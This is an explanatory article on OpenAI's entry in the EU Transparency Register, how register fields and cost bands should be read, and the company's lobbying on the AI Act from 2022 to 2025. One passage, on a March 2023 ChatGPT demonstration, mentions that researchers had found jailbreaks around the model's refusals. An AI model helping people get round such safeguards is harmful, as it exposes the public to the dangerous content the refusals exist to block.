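# OpenAI's EU Transparency Register entry and its lobbying in Brussels, 2022–2025

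## How the EU Transparency Register works and how to read an entry

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has an entry in the EU Transparency Register, the public database in which organisations that lobby the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission declare their lobbying staff, spending and interests. Journalists, researchers and campaigners use the entry to see what resources the company puts into influencing EU law, above all the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI among the AI companies contributing to a rise in the digital industry's lobbying spending. OpenAI itself supplies almost all the information in its entry, and several fields have narrower meanings than their labels suggest.

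### Who has to register, and why

The European Parliament and the European Commission set up a joint register in 2011. The Council of the EU joined ten years later through the three institutions' *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), in force since 1 July 2021. The agreement's full title contains the words "mandatory transparency register", yet the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* describe registration as voluntary. Both descriptions are right in a way, because the agreement binds the three institutions and not the lobbyists. A company that never registers pays no fine, but each institution restricts certain kinds of access to registered lobbyists, a principle known as conditionality.

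Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), three officials who run the register for the institutions, set out in *Transparency in European Public Affairs* which activities required registration in November 2025. At the Commission, Commissioners, their private offices (cabinets) and all managers may meet only registered lobbyists. At the Council, lobbyists must register to meet the Secretary-General or directors-general, attend thematic briefings and speak at public events. Parliament requires registration for getting an access pass, speaking at or co-hosting events on its premises, joining the informal cross-party intergroups and meeting its managers. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) are a large exception, since Parliament merely recommends that they meet only registered lobbyists.

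Under the register's rules, lobbying is any activity that aims to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. This includes meetings, consultation responses, position papers, draft amendments, open letters and commissioned research, whether the lobbyist works in Brussels, San Francisco or anywhere else. The 2021 agreement excludes legal advice on complying with existing law, submissions in legal or administrative proceedings, and replies to "direct and specific requests" from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise. The exemption for replies could matter for an AI company, since officials who write rules for a new technology have reason to ask its makers how it works.

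Enforcement is mild. The register's secretariat can investigate a complaint, remove an entry, publish the measure and bar the organisation from registering again for between 20 working days and two years. If the complaint is mainly about inaccurate or outdated information, the registrant can stay on the register by correcting it within 20 working days of hearing of the complaint. LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, argues in *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) that only a legally binding register would bring meaningful sanctions. But when the agreement on the register came up for review, member states' delegations saw no need in June 2025 to revise it, according to the Council of the EU's *Interinstitutional Agreement on a mandatory Transparency Register* (2025).

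### The fields of an entry

An entry begins with the registrant's name, legal form and address. A corporate group registers once, for the parent and every subsidiary it controls, so the name may belong to any company in the group. Raphaël Kergueno of the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU notes in *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026) that a group may also give a subsidiary's location as its own, so Google lists Ireland and the Chinese carmaker BYD lists the Netherlands. Readers have to look further down, under "membership and affiliation", to see which OpenAI companies an entry covers.

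The registration date is when the organisation joined the register, which may be later than its first contact with officials. Until 2025 a company could meet a Commission director or head of unit without registering.

The entry then lists files, the laws and policies that the registrant tries to influence. Registrants should enter specific titles, such as "Digital Services Act", and not broad areas such as "climate". But Corporate Europe Observatory's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a set of training slides for journalists, warns of "little consistency" in how organisations describe their issues. A search for "AI Act" can therefore miss an entry that uses the regulation's formal title. The Commission's systems add some items to the entry automatically, including memberships of its expert groups and contributions to public consultations for which the registrant gave its registration number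 and agreed to publication.

The staff field holds two numbers that people often confuse, a headcount and a full-time equivalent (FTE). The headcount includes everybody who lobbies the EU for the organisation, including interns and consultants. To calculate the FTE, the registrant picks 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of a full-time job for each person, and the register adds these up. Ten people who each spend a tenth of their time on EU lobbying count as one FTE, the same as one full-time lobbyist. The headcount can be much larger than the FTE for a company whose executives fly in for a few meetings a year.

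An entry names the people who hold passes to the European Parliament, and the register adds these names automatically when Parliament issues the passes. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the passes and the Commission's lists of meetings are the only data in an entry that lobbyists do not supply. The passes offer a small check on the rest of the entry, because everyone who holds one must also be included in the headcount. A low number of passes is weak evidence that an organisation lobbies little, though, because a lobbyist can lobby the Commission for years without one.

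A company's entry has a separate field for outside help, where it must name every consultancy or law firm that lobbies the EU on its behalf and give a cost range for each. For firms hired in the current year, it gives only the name. The consultancy has to register too and list its clients and the revenue from each, so the reader can find the same contract in both entries. Both amounts describe the same payment, so adding them together would count it twice.

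The membership field lists trade associations and similar bodies. An association lobbies under its own entry and with its own budget, so a company's declared spending can considerably understate the lobbying done on its behalf.

### The cost band and the year it covers

A company declares its yearly spending on EU lobbying as a range, here called a cost band. The register's guidelines list what goes into the sum:

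- pay for lobbying staff, in proportion to their FTE, and a matching share of rent and office costs
- campaigns, advertising, events and publications
- travel, accommodation and fees for attending events
- consultants and other outsourced work
- the part of each association's membership fee that pays for lobbying
- any other cost of lobbying the EU

Registrants count office costs and membership fees in proportion to the EU lobbying they fund. If an office with 25 employees costs €100,000 a year and the equivalent of five full-time staff work on lobbying, the company counts €20,000. If an association spends 60 per cent of its time on EU lobbying, its members count 60 per cent of their membership fees. Registrants make these estimates themselves and should keep a record of the calculation in case the secretariat asks for it. The secretariat checked 4,441 existing entries in 2024, but registrants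 remain responsible for accuracy, and some declared figures contain errors.

The spending bands widen as the sums grow. Between €100,000 and €1 million, each band is €100,000 wide. Above that, the width rises to €250,000, then €500,000 and then €1 million, and the top band is open-ended from €10 million. The bands are quite coarse at the lower end, where a company that goes from €100,000 to €199,000 nearly doubles its spending but stays in the same band, while one that goes from €195,000 to €205,000 moves up a band. A comparison of two years can therefore give only a minimum and a maximum for the change.

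The band covers the last financial year the company had closed when it registered or made its latest annual update. A company whose accounts follow the calendar year therefore declares its 2025 spending in 2026. If its annual update falls in October, its entry will normally still show the 2024 figure in September 2026. A newly formed organisation may omit its costs for up to 24 months, so a missing figure does not necessarily mean it spent nothing.

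Staff numbers should be current, while the cost band covers the closed year. Dividing the cost band by the FTE figure therefore mixes two periods and tends to give too low a result for a company that has been hiring quickly. The comparison is further complicated because, under the guidelines, registrants calculate staff costs for the closed year from the FTE figure they declare now.

### Past figures and LobbyFacts

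The register's website shows only the current version of an entry. According to the guidelines, earlier declarations remain available on the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu. That is hard to reconcile with LobbyFacts, a free database built on the register, which describes its archive going back to February 2012 as "no longer available anywhere else". LobbyFacts is the easier place to follow one organisation over time, because it arranges old and new declarations by registrant.

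Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), a Brussels research and campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, runs LobbyFacts with LobbyControl. Both groups want stricter lobbying rules, and their commentary reflects this, but the database itself copies the official data once a day, including its mistakes. It also offers filters to screen out implausible entries. The figures can still be out of date because many lobbyists update their entries only once a year.

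### Which meetings become public

Until the end of 2024, the Commission published the lobby meetings of Commissioners, their cabinets and its directors-general, who head its departments. This covered around 400 people, according to The Good Lobby's *The European Commission increases transparency*. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) extended the duty from 1 January 2025 to all staff with management functions, down to heads of unit. Kergueno puts the number of officials under the new rules at more than 1,400. Within two weeks of a meeting, they must publish the date, place, subject, the official's name and function, and the name of the organisation they met, but not the names of the people who represented it.

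The new rules also require minutes that record the main points and the positions each side took. A parallel decision by the European Commission applies the same duty to Commissioners and their cabinets. For earlier meetings, the public record was usually little more than a one-line subject, and sometimes no other record existed. In one case before the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, a complainant had asked for the records of 15 high-level lobby meetings, and the Commission confirmed that it held no minutes or similar records for 12 of them.

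The 2025 change also makes meeting counts from before and after it hard to compare. Kergueno counted 27,523 Commission lobby meetings between December 2024 and April 2026, more than in the entire previous five-year term. Much of that increase must come from the wider duty to publish, and a rise in any one company's listed meetings after January 2025 should be discounted for the same reason.

MEPs follow separate rules and must publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, and those of their assistants, whether or not the lobbyist is registered. Parliament extended this duty to all members in September 2023, in response to the Qatargate corruption scandal. Previously, it had applied only to committee chairs and the members who steered a file through Parliament. Only slightly more than half of MEPs enter organisations under their official register names, so a search of these records for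 "OpenAI" should include variants such as "Open AI".

Much lobbying does not have to be published. Commission staff below head of unit, who do much of the drafting, have no duty to publish their meetings. The publication rules also do not cover chance encounters, emails or letters. Outsiders generally see emails and letters only after requesting access to documents.

National governments are a larger gap, because their ministers and diplomats negotiate EU laws in the Council, and the Council's conditions cover only its own secretariat. Some countries keep their own registers, and those in Germany and Ireland show OpenAI lobbying that does not appear among the meetings in the EU register. The German parliament's register has listed the company's Dublin subsidiary since April 2024 (Bundestag Lobbyregister, *OpenAI Ireland Ltd*, 2026). In another German entry, the consultancy GC Germany declares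 that it contacts members of parliament, their staff and ministry staff for OpenAI about putting the AI Act into German law (Bundestag Lobbyregister, *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts (2024/1689) in nationale Gesetzgebung*, 2025). The Irish register lists two virtual meetings with public officials (Lobbying.ie, *OpenAI Ireland Ltd. (OpenAI)*).

### Dates of the AI Act and the Code of Practice

Apart from its bans, the AI Act puts its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. It sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out how those providers can meet their duties.

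| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its negotiating position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal in trilogue, the closed talks between Parliament, Council and Commission |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then Council, approve the final text |
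| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 30 September 2024 | Drafting of the Code of Practice begins |
| 10 July 2025 | Commission publishes the final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models start to apply |
| November 2025 | Commission proposes changes to the AI Act in its "Digital Omnibus" |

Parliament negotiated with the Council for six months after its vote in June 2023, so Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* is mistaken in calling the text approved that day the final text of the law. The Commission's older rules on meetings applied throughout the legislative phase, though all MEPs had to publish their meetings from September 2023. The Commission's rules changed in January 2025, while the Code was being drafted, so the last six months of drafting should have left a much fuller public record than any earlier period.

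## What OpenAI has declared, year by year, and how to check it

Only OpenAI's successive cost bands, which LobbyFacts archives, can show whether its declared EU spending rose. Accounts of tech lobbying that draw on the Transparency Register do not always quote these figures. Agence Europe cites the company's recent arrival in Brussels as one reason for the sector's growth, but gives no sum for it. This does not show that OpenAI's declared spending rose, because a newcomer adds to the sector's total even if its own spending then stays flat. LobbyControl discusses the budgets of Meta, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft in its 2026 lobby league, but not OpenAI's.

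### Declared figures in Brussels and Berlin

OpenAI's German declarations cover three financial years, but only its lobbying of the German parliament and federal government. The earliest version, in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), dates from 12 April 2024, a month after the European Parliament approved the AI Act. Sandro Gianella, then OpenAI's head of policy and partnerships for Europe and the Middle East, had registered as an individual. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) lists OpenAI Ireland Ltd, the group's Dublin subsidiary, under the same register number, R006620. The 2025 figures are in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

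| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU register** | | | |
| Cost band | | | |
| FTE and Parliament passes | | | |
| Consultancies and memberships | | | |
| **German register** | | | |
| Declared spending | €1–10,000 | €10,001–20,000 | €180,001–190,000 |
| FTE | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Lobbyists named in the entry | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Hired outside lobbyists | no | no | yes |
| Memberships listed | none | none | Bitkom, GovTech Deutschland |
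| Source and date of entry | Bundestag, 12 April 2024 | Bundestag, 2 December 2025 | Bundestag, 5 August 2026 |

The blank cells are unknown values, not zeros. The name of the company registered in Brussels, its registration number and its registration date are also unknown. They can't be inferred from the German entry, because a group may register with the EU under any of its companies.

Declared spending in Germany clearly rose. Of the four lobbyists named in December 2025, only Julie Lavet and Guido Brinkel were still listed in August 2026, alongside four new names. Split among six people, 0.25 FTE is about 4 per cent of a full-time job each, but this is only a rough figure because the names are from August 2026 and the FTE covers 2025.

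The German entry gives a total of €0 under membership fees. This line appears with public grants and donations, where registrants declare money they receive, so it does not cover any fees OpenAI pays to Bitkom, the German digital industry association.

### What the bands allow a reader to conclude

Suppose a company moves from the EU band of €100,000–199,999 to the band of €200,000–299,999. (These figures are not OpenAI's.) Its spending could have risen by as little as one euro, from €199,999 to €200,000, or by almost 200 per cent, from €100,000 to €299,999. The register would look the same in either case. A headline saying that the company had "doubled" its lobbying would be based on the convention of comparing the lower ends of the two bands, not on a measurement of its spending.

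The German bands are much narrower at this level, at €10,000 wide, but they have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. OpenAI moved from €1–10,000 for 2023 to €10,001–20,000 for 2024, and the increase could have been anywhere from €1 to €19,999. A percentage is useless here because the 2023 figure could be as low as €1.

OpenAI's declared German spending rose from a very small base, between €10,001 and €20,000 in 2024, to between €180,001 and €190,000 in 2025. It therefore grew by at least €160,001 (from €20,000 to €180,001), or about ninefold, and by at most €179,999 (from €10,001 to €190,000), or about nineteenfold.

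Staff time explains little of the increase in declared spending, since the full-time equivalent (FTE) figure rose only from 0.20 to 0.25. Declared spending per FTE was between €50,000 and €100,000 in 2024 and between €720,000 and €760,000 in 2025. Assuming a full-time post cost OpenAI €200,000 a year, a quarter of a post would account for €50,000 and leave at least €130,000 for other things. Outside help is the most likely explanation, as the August 2026 entry is the first of the three to mention hired third parties. This is an inference, because the entry does not break down the total.

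### Checks on the EU entry

Readers can check OpenAI's EU entry by dividing both ends of its cost band by its number of full-time-equivalent (FTE) lobbyists. This gives a range for spending per full-time lobbyist, which has to cover rent, travel and events as well as pay. LobbyControl questions several entries where this figure seems too low. The airline KLM declares a Brussels office and 3 FTE on €100,000–199,999, or €33,000–67,000 per lobbyist. The European Biogas Association had 12 FTE on €50,000–99,999, or at most €8,333 each. It also listed €156,000 in payments to three outside firms, more than its declared budget.

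A low ratio is a reason to ask questions, but a fast-growing company can have one without misreporting anything. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure*, citing the Financial Times, put the company's global affairs team at three people at the start of 2023 and 35 when the article was written, with 50 planned by the end of that year. Those figures are worldwide and don't show how many people lobbied the EU. But similar growth in Brussels would lower the ratio, because the staff figure is more recent than the cost band.

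Parliament passes are better compared with headcount than with FTE. The defence industry association ASD holds 14 passes but declares only 2.25 FTE. It explains that 18 employees each spend between 10 and 50 per cent of their time on lobbying. These figures are compatible, since 18 people at 10 per cent would make 1.8 FTE. LobbyControl still doubts ASD's budget figure of €300,000–399,999, partly because ASD declared over €1.5 million in 2011–12.

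Checking a company's use of consultancies requires both the company's register entry and the consultancy's. The food company Danone declares €50,000–99,999 for the services of Acumen Public Affairs in 2025, but LobbyControl found no mention of Danone in Acumen's entry for the same period. The consultancy's entry can also supply missing names. OpenAI mentions third parties in its German register entry without naming any, but the consultancy GC Germany names OpenAI as a client in its own entry.

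Consultancy fees also come in ranges, so subtracting them from the total gives only a range. In another invented example, a company declares €200,000–299,999 in total and €50,000–99,999 for one consultancy. Its remaining costs could be between €100,001 and €249,999. Subtracting the two lower ends and reporting €150,000 as the company's in-house spending would be wrong.

Lobbying through trade associations is harder to account for, because the associations declare their own budgets. Readers can note Bitkom's budget beside OpenAI's figure, but adding the two would count OpenAI's membership fee twice and include lobbying that Bitkom does for its other members. LobbyControl also suspects that associations declare only a fraction of what they spend on influencing the EU. Its example is CropLife EU, the pesticide industry's association, which declares up to €1.5 million and does not count scientific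 studies and much of its other work as lobbying.

Commissioned research raises the same difficulty, because the people who produce it may not regard it as lobbying. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, describes reports on EU digital laws that Amazon and Google commissioned from economic consultancies. One consultancy, Oxera, told SOMO that its work was not lobbying but "evidence-based analysis that informs policy debates". A client that agrees could leave the cost out of its declaration in good faith. SOMO's examples do not concern OpenAI.

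The national registers can be used to check people and contacts. OpenAI's returns on the Irish register, Lobbying.ie, record meetings but not spending. One return lists a one-hour meeting at the annual conference of IDA, the Irish agency that attracts foreign investment. Another includes a visit to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters by a delegation led by Simon Harris, the Tánaiste (deputy prime minister), and a minister's attendance at an OpenAI event for small businesses in Dublin.

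Released documents can fill in what such returns leave out. The Currency's *OpenAI and Ireland* (2025) used freedom of information files to reconstruct OpenAI's contacts with the Irish enterprise department in autumn 2024, when the company wanted to know how Ireland would enforce the AI Act. The contacts began with a dinner at an industry event in Galway in September, followed by a formal meeting in October. The article names Martin Signoux and Julie Lavet, who both also appear in the German entry of August 2026. The same small group evidently works across several capitals, and the full-time-equivalent figure in any one register covers only part of its time. A contact missing from the Irish returns would not in itself indicate a breach, because the returns cover only designated public officials.

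### The 2025 complaint

The best evidence on the register's accuracy comes from a complaint that LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory made in 2025, after their first ranking of big spenders, *The EU's lobby league table* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025). The groups thought 12 of the 175 entries declaring at least €1 million were implausibly high, including those of the lift maker KONE and the Federation of Employers of Ukraine. They suspected other organisations of declaring too little, and asked the register's secretariat to investigate both kinds of case.

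The secretariat's investigation led to changes worth €47,745,000, according to LobbyControl:

| Change to the register | Amount |
|---|---|
| Added to entries that had declared too little | €2,450,000 |
| Cut from entries that had declared too much | €23,145,000 |
| Declared in entries that were removed | €22,150,000 |

About 95 per cent of the total was therefore money that should not have been in the register. This is slightly at odds with the groups' emphasis on under-reporting, which they call a significant problem, but the sums probably understate how common under-reporting is. An absurdly high figure stands out in any ranking of big spenders, while a company that declares €300,000 instead of €900,000 never appears in a ranking that begins at €1 million. The secretariat did find substantial under-reporting by nine corporate lobbies. Nestlé added €850,000 to its declaration and the fertiliser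 company Yara added €600,000, together well over half of the additions.

The secretariat had also missed the errors in its routine checks. In their 2026 league table, the groups again excluded 16 of 189 entries as implausibly high. None of the 16 had a Brussels office or a Parliament pass, and most had held few or no high-level meetings with the Commission.

LobbyControl does not name OpenAI among the doubtful cases in its 2026 report, and nothing in the reported outcome of the complaint suggests that OpenAI misdeclared its spending. But the episode shows that a figure can stay in the register for months without anyone checking it, so it is safer to write that a company "declared" a sum than that it "spent" it.

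### OpenAI beside the largest tech companies

The largest tech companies declare lobbying budgets in the millions. The 2026 lobby league uses the lower end of each cost band, as declared on 11 May 2026, and compares it with the figure for the same date in 2020. The 2020 figures below are derived from the increases LobbyControl reports.

| Company | Declared in 2020 | Declared in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
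| Meta | €4.25 million | €10 million or more |
| Amazon | €1.75 million | €9 million |
| Apple | €2 million | €8 million |
| Microsoft | €5 million | €7 million |

Amazon's declared budget grew about fivefold in six years. Meta's has reached the open-ended top band, so the register will not show any further increase.

The digital industry as a whole declared a total of €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023), which counted 651 companies and business associations. Agence Europe gives €151 million for 2025, an increase of 55.6 per cent in four years. The total rises when existing lobbyists declare more or when new ones register, so it doesn't show the trend at any one company. A hypothetical newcomer declaring €380,000 would account for 1 per cent of the €38 million increase between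 2023 and 2025.

Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, summarises a Financial Times analysis published that October, which found that Google, Apple and Amazon each had more meetings with Parliament and Commission officials than any single European company. The analysis's spending figures broadly match the lobby league, with Amazon and Meta close to €10 million, Apple at €8 million, Microsoft at €7 million and Google at €4.5 million. Kitson does not report OpenAI's spending.

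OpenAI does appear in a separate count that Kitson takes from the trade publication Emerce, covering Commission meetings from 2025 to September 2026. Emerce lists it among the American companies with the most meetings, along with Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and Anthropic. Three of those companies declare at least €7 million a year. OpenAI's inclusion doesn't show how large its own budget is, since a meeting costs little and officials may have their own reasons to see a leading AI developer.

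OpenAI's filings in the United States give quarterly spending in dollar amounts rather than bands. OpenAI OpCo, LLC submits these forms, such as OpenAI's *Lobbying Report*, to Congress under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), the company spent $560,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, a rise of about 79 per cent. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in that quarter of 2026 and Meta $7.1 million. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter, slightly less than Nvidia's $1.25 million. These figures cover lobbying in Washington, so they cannot fill the blank years in the EU table.

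## OpenAI's meetings and requests during the AI Act negotiations

OpenAI lobbied on the AI Act for more than two years before the law entered into force in August 2024. Much of the evidence comes from documents that journalists and campaigners requested under the EU's access rules. The fullest account is a June 2023 TIME investigation, which drew on Commission records and a seven-page white paper in which OpenAI asked for changes to the draft law.

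### First contacts in 2022

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, in what TIME describes as the first such meeting. According to the Commission's record, the employees feared that the Act would treat general-purpose AI as high-risk, and they asked how they could help. A Commission source told TIME that officials came away thinking that OpenAI, like other big tech companies, feared "overregulation". The source added that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

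There was at least one earlier meeting. In response to da Silva's May 2023 request, *Exchanges with OpenAI*, the Commission released files that include notes of meetings on 13 April and 16 June 2022. The June meeting is presumably the one TIME describes, and the accounts are compatible if the April meeting took place online or outside Brussels. The files also include feedback to a public consultation on the Commission's 2020 AI white paper, so OpenAI may have commented on EU plans for AI two years before these meetings.

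OpenAI's registration date is unknown, so it may not have been on the Transparency Register at the time of its 2022 meetings. Either way, it probably broke no rule, because the Commission required registration only for meetings with Commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, and no account places anyone of that rank at those meetings. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* confirms that officials below that rank did not have to publish their meetings either. OpenAI should have been registered by 31 March 2023, when it met a director-general, and if it was not, the Commission broke its own rule.

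### From the ChatGPT demonstration to the final votes

At the meeting on 31 March 2023, OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features. One of its employees told officials that "learning by operating", the company's term for releasing a model and adjusting it in response to public use, was "of great importance". OpenAI also said it could instruct its AI to refuse to explain, for example, how to make dangerous substances. TIME pointed out that researchers had found jailbreaks, which are ways around such refusals.

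The official was Roberto Viola, director-general of the Commission's digital department, according to the Commission's files. OpenAI also met the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, the Commissioner in charge of digital policy and competition, on the same day. Vranken requested the minutes of that meeting for Corporate Europe Observatory (*Meetings on the AI Act*, 2023). The Commission at first sent documents about a different OpenAI meeting and released the correct ones only after Vranken complained.

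Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured Europe that May and told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft Act. He said OpenAI would try to comply but could "cease operating" in the EU if it found that it couldn't. He soon withdrew the remark and said the company had no plans to leave. The remark had little visible effect on Parliament, which voted a few weeks later for new duties on companies like OpenAI.

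OpenAI asked to meet Vestager during the tour and met members of her cabinet on 31 May, according to files released to Henning (2023), *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*. Altman met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen around the same time. The newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week* reported that he would also meet Thierry Breton, the Commissioner for the internal market, in San Francisco in June to discuss an "AI Pact" of voluntary commitments. Da Silva's files contain an undated note of a San Francisco meeting that may be this one.

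Contacts continued during the trilogue. *Documents related to several meetings 05.09*, a second request by Henning (2023), shows that Breton's cabinet met OpenAI on 26 September 2023. In January 2024, a month after negotiators reached a deal, Fortune (2024) reported that Vestager planned to meet OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in the United States.

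On 21 March 2024, OpenAI met Olivier Guersent, the head of the Commission's competition department. The company's general counsel had asked for the meeting, according to emails released to Da Silva (2025, *Meeting with OpenAI 21 March 2024*). The meeting probably concerned competition law more than the AI Act, since an antitrust unit handled the request for documents and Parliament had approved the Act eight days earlier.

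This list is probably incomplete. The competition department refused to give Stolton, a Bloomberg journalist, any documents on OpenAI (*Open AI / Chat GPT*, 2023). One of its reasons was that it had to protect merger investigations, but Stolton found no merger case involving the company on the Commission's website. Da Silva waited more than six months for the first set of files, until the negotiations were almost over. The Commission should normally have released them within 15 working days.

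### OpenAI's share of the lobbying in 2023

OpenAI had seven meetings with MEPs on AI in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. The group used data gathered on 12 October 2023 by Parltrack, a project that collects Parliament's records. MEPs had reported 12,924 meetings for that year, and the group counted those that mentioned AI, in any language, in the title or the field for related files. It found 277, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations and about a tenth were with civil society.

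Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most meetings. OpenAI was a newcomer among the top lobbyists. Four of its seven meetings took place in March, when MEPs were debating whether to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Google and Microsoft also had four each that month, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven, out of 67 in all. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT's capabilities, promised it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility".

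The count of seven meetings is a minimum because most MEPs did not have to publish their meetings until November 2023, when rules that Parliament had adopted in September took effect. A search for "AI" also misses meetings with vague titles such as "digital policy", and the data stop two months before the final deal.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry also dominated meetings at the Commission. Senior officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The group does not give OpenAI's share, but it notes that Google alone had ten meetings with Commissioners and their cabinets. The figures are good evidence of unequal access, but they don't show how officials acted on what they heard, or how many requests from each side they turned down.

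### The white paper's four requests

OpenAI sent its white paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT. TIME compared OpenAI's requests with Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023, which it incorrectly called the final text of the Act. The table also covers Regulation 2024/1689, the law the EU adopted a year later.

| OpenAI's request | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act |
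|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose systems | Granted, but with separate duties | Granted, but with separate duties |
| No high-risk category for human-seeming content | Granted | Granted |
| No new assessment after safety updates | Only for planned changes | Only for planned changes |
| Narrower high-risk categories in education and employment | Largely granted | Largely granted |

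OpenAI made its first request in response to a Council draft of 15 June 2022, the day before the company met with the Commission. The draft exempted providers of general-purpose systems if their instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI objected that this condition would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

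OpenAI had a point about the incentive, but its solution relied heavily on providers' own judgement. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME that the company was basically saying "trust us to self-regulate". Muller's statement to the German parliament, *Stellungnahme Muller*, proposed instead that a system should count as high-risk if its provider could reasonably foresee that others would use it for a high-risk purpose.

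Parliament created a separate category of "foundation models" rather than take either course. OpenAI told TIME it supported the separate category. Providers of foundation models would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have to tell users that AI had produced the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

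The adopted Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, which OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page says the company does. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use generally takes on the high-risk duties itself.

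Second, OpenAI opposed an amendment in an April 2022 draft report by two parliamentary committees. The amendment would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text that people could mistake for human writing, or deceptive audio or video of real people. OpenAI warned that this could make GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and its image generator DALL·E "inherently high-risk". It wanted legislators to rely on the Act's labelling rules instead, and mentioned watermarking as a possible safeguard. The EU met this request more fully than OpenAI's others. Parliament left the amendment out of its position, and the adopted Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way.

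The third request had much less success. The draft required high-risk systems to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". OpenAI wanted to exempt changes that made a system safer, such as an update to deal with new forms of hate speech, as long as the provider did not expect them to harm anyone's health, safety or rights. If harm appeared, the provider would undo the change and have the system reassessed. Parliament and the adopted Act instead exempted changes that the provider had planned at the time of the first assessment, so an unplanned safety fix can still require a new assessment. OpenAI had little at stake here and conceded in a footnote that the requirement might not apply to it as a provider of general-purpose systems.

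OpenAI asked for narrower high-risk categories in education and employment. It agreed that AI used to make hiring decisions should be high-risk, but objected that the draft also covered "advertising vacancies", citing a customer that used GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions. It made the same argument about using AI to draft exam questions for teachers to edit. It wanted the Act to focus on uses with a "material impact" on a person's opportunities.

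Parliament's position narrowed "advertising vacancies" to targeted job advertisements. It also let companies argue that a system on the high-risk list posed no significant risk, if they notified the authorities. The adopted Act has a similar exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions, including those that only do preparatory work or improve something a person has already done. The company judges for itself whether a system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A tool for drafting job descriptions would probably qualify, although the Commission was still consulting on how to interpret the exemptions in 2025, according to Steptoe's *European Commission Launches Stakeholder Consultation on the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025).

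### Did the lobbying change the law?

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, read the white paper for TIME and said, "They got what they asked for." Leufer thought the exemption for systems that only assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the tech companies' campaign against classifying general-purpose systems as high-risk appeared to have worked.

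OpenAI replied that it had written the paper "at the request of policymakers" and had commented on the draft from its experience of deploying systems like GPT-3. This account may well be true, but legislators can be influenced by advice they asked for. The paper also proposed new wording for several provisions, which went beyond explaining the technology.

The order of events suggests that the white paper was not decisive. In December 2022, three months after OpenAI sent it, the Council adopted a position that kept the misuse clause OpenAI wanted to delete. The Council also proposed applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details to the Commission. In March 2023, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Act, proposed high-risk status for systems that generate complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI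 had opposed much the same idea six months earlier.

Parliament dropped the proposal between March and June, just after the busiest month of lobbying. The timing fits the critics' account, but the proposal also had opponents inside Parliament. Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, said it "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". Unlike the Commission, MEPs don't have to release documents about their meetings, so it is hard to tell whether lobbying changed their minds or encouraged views they already held.

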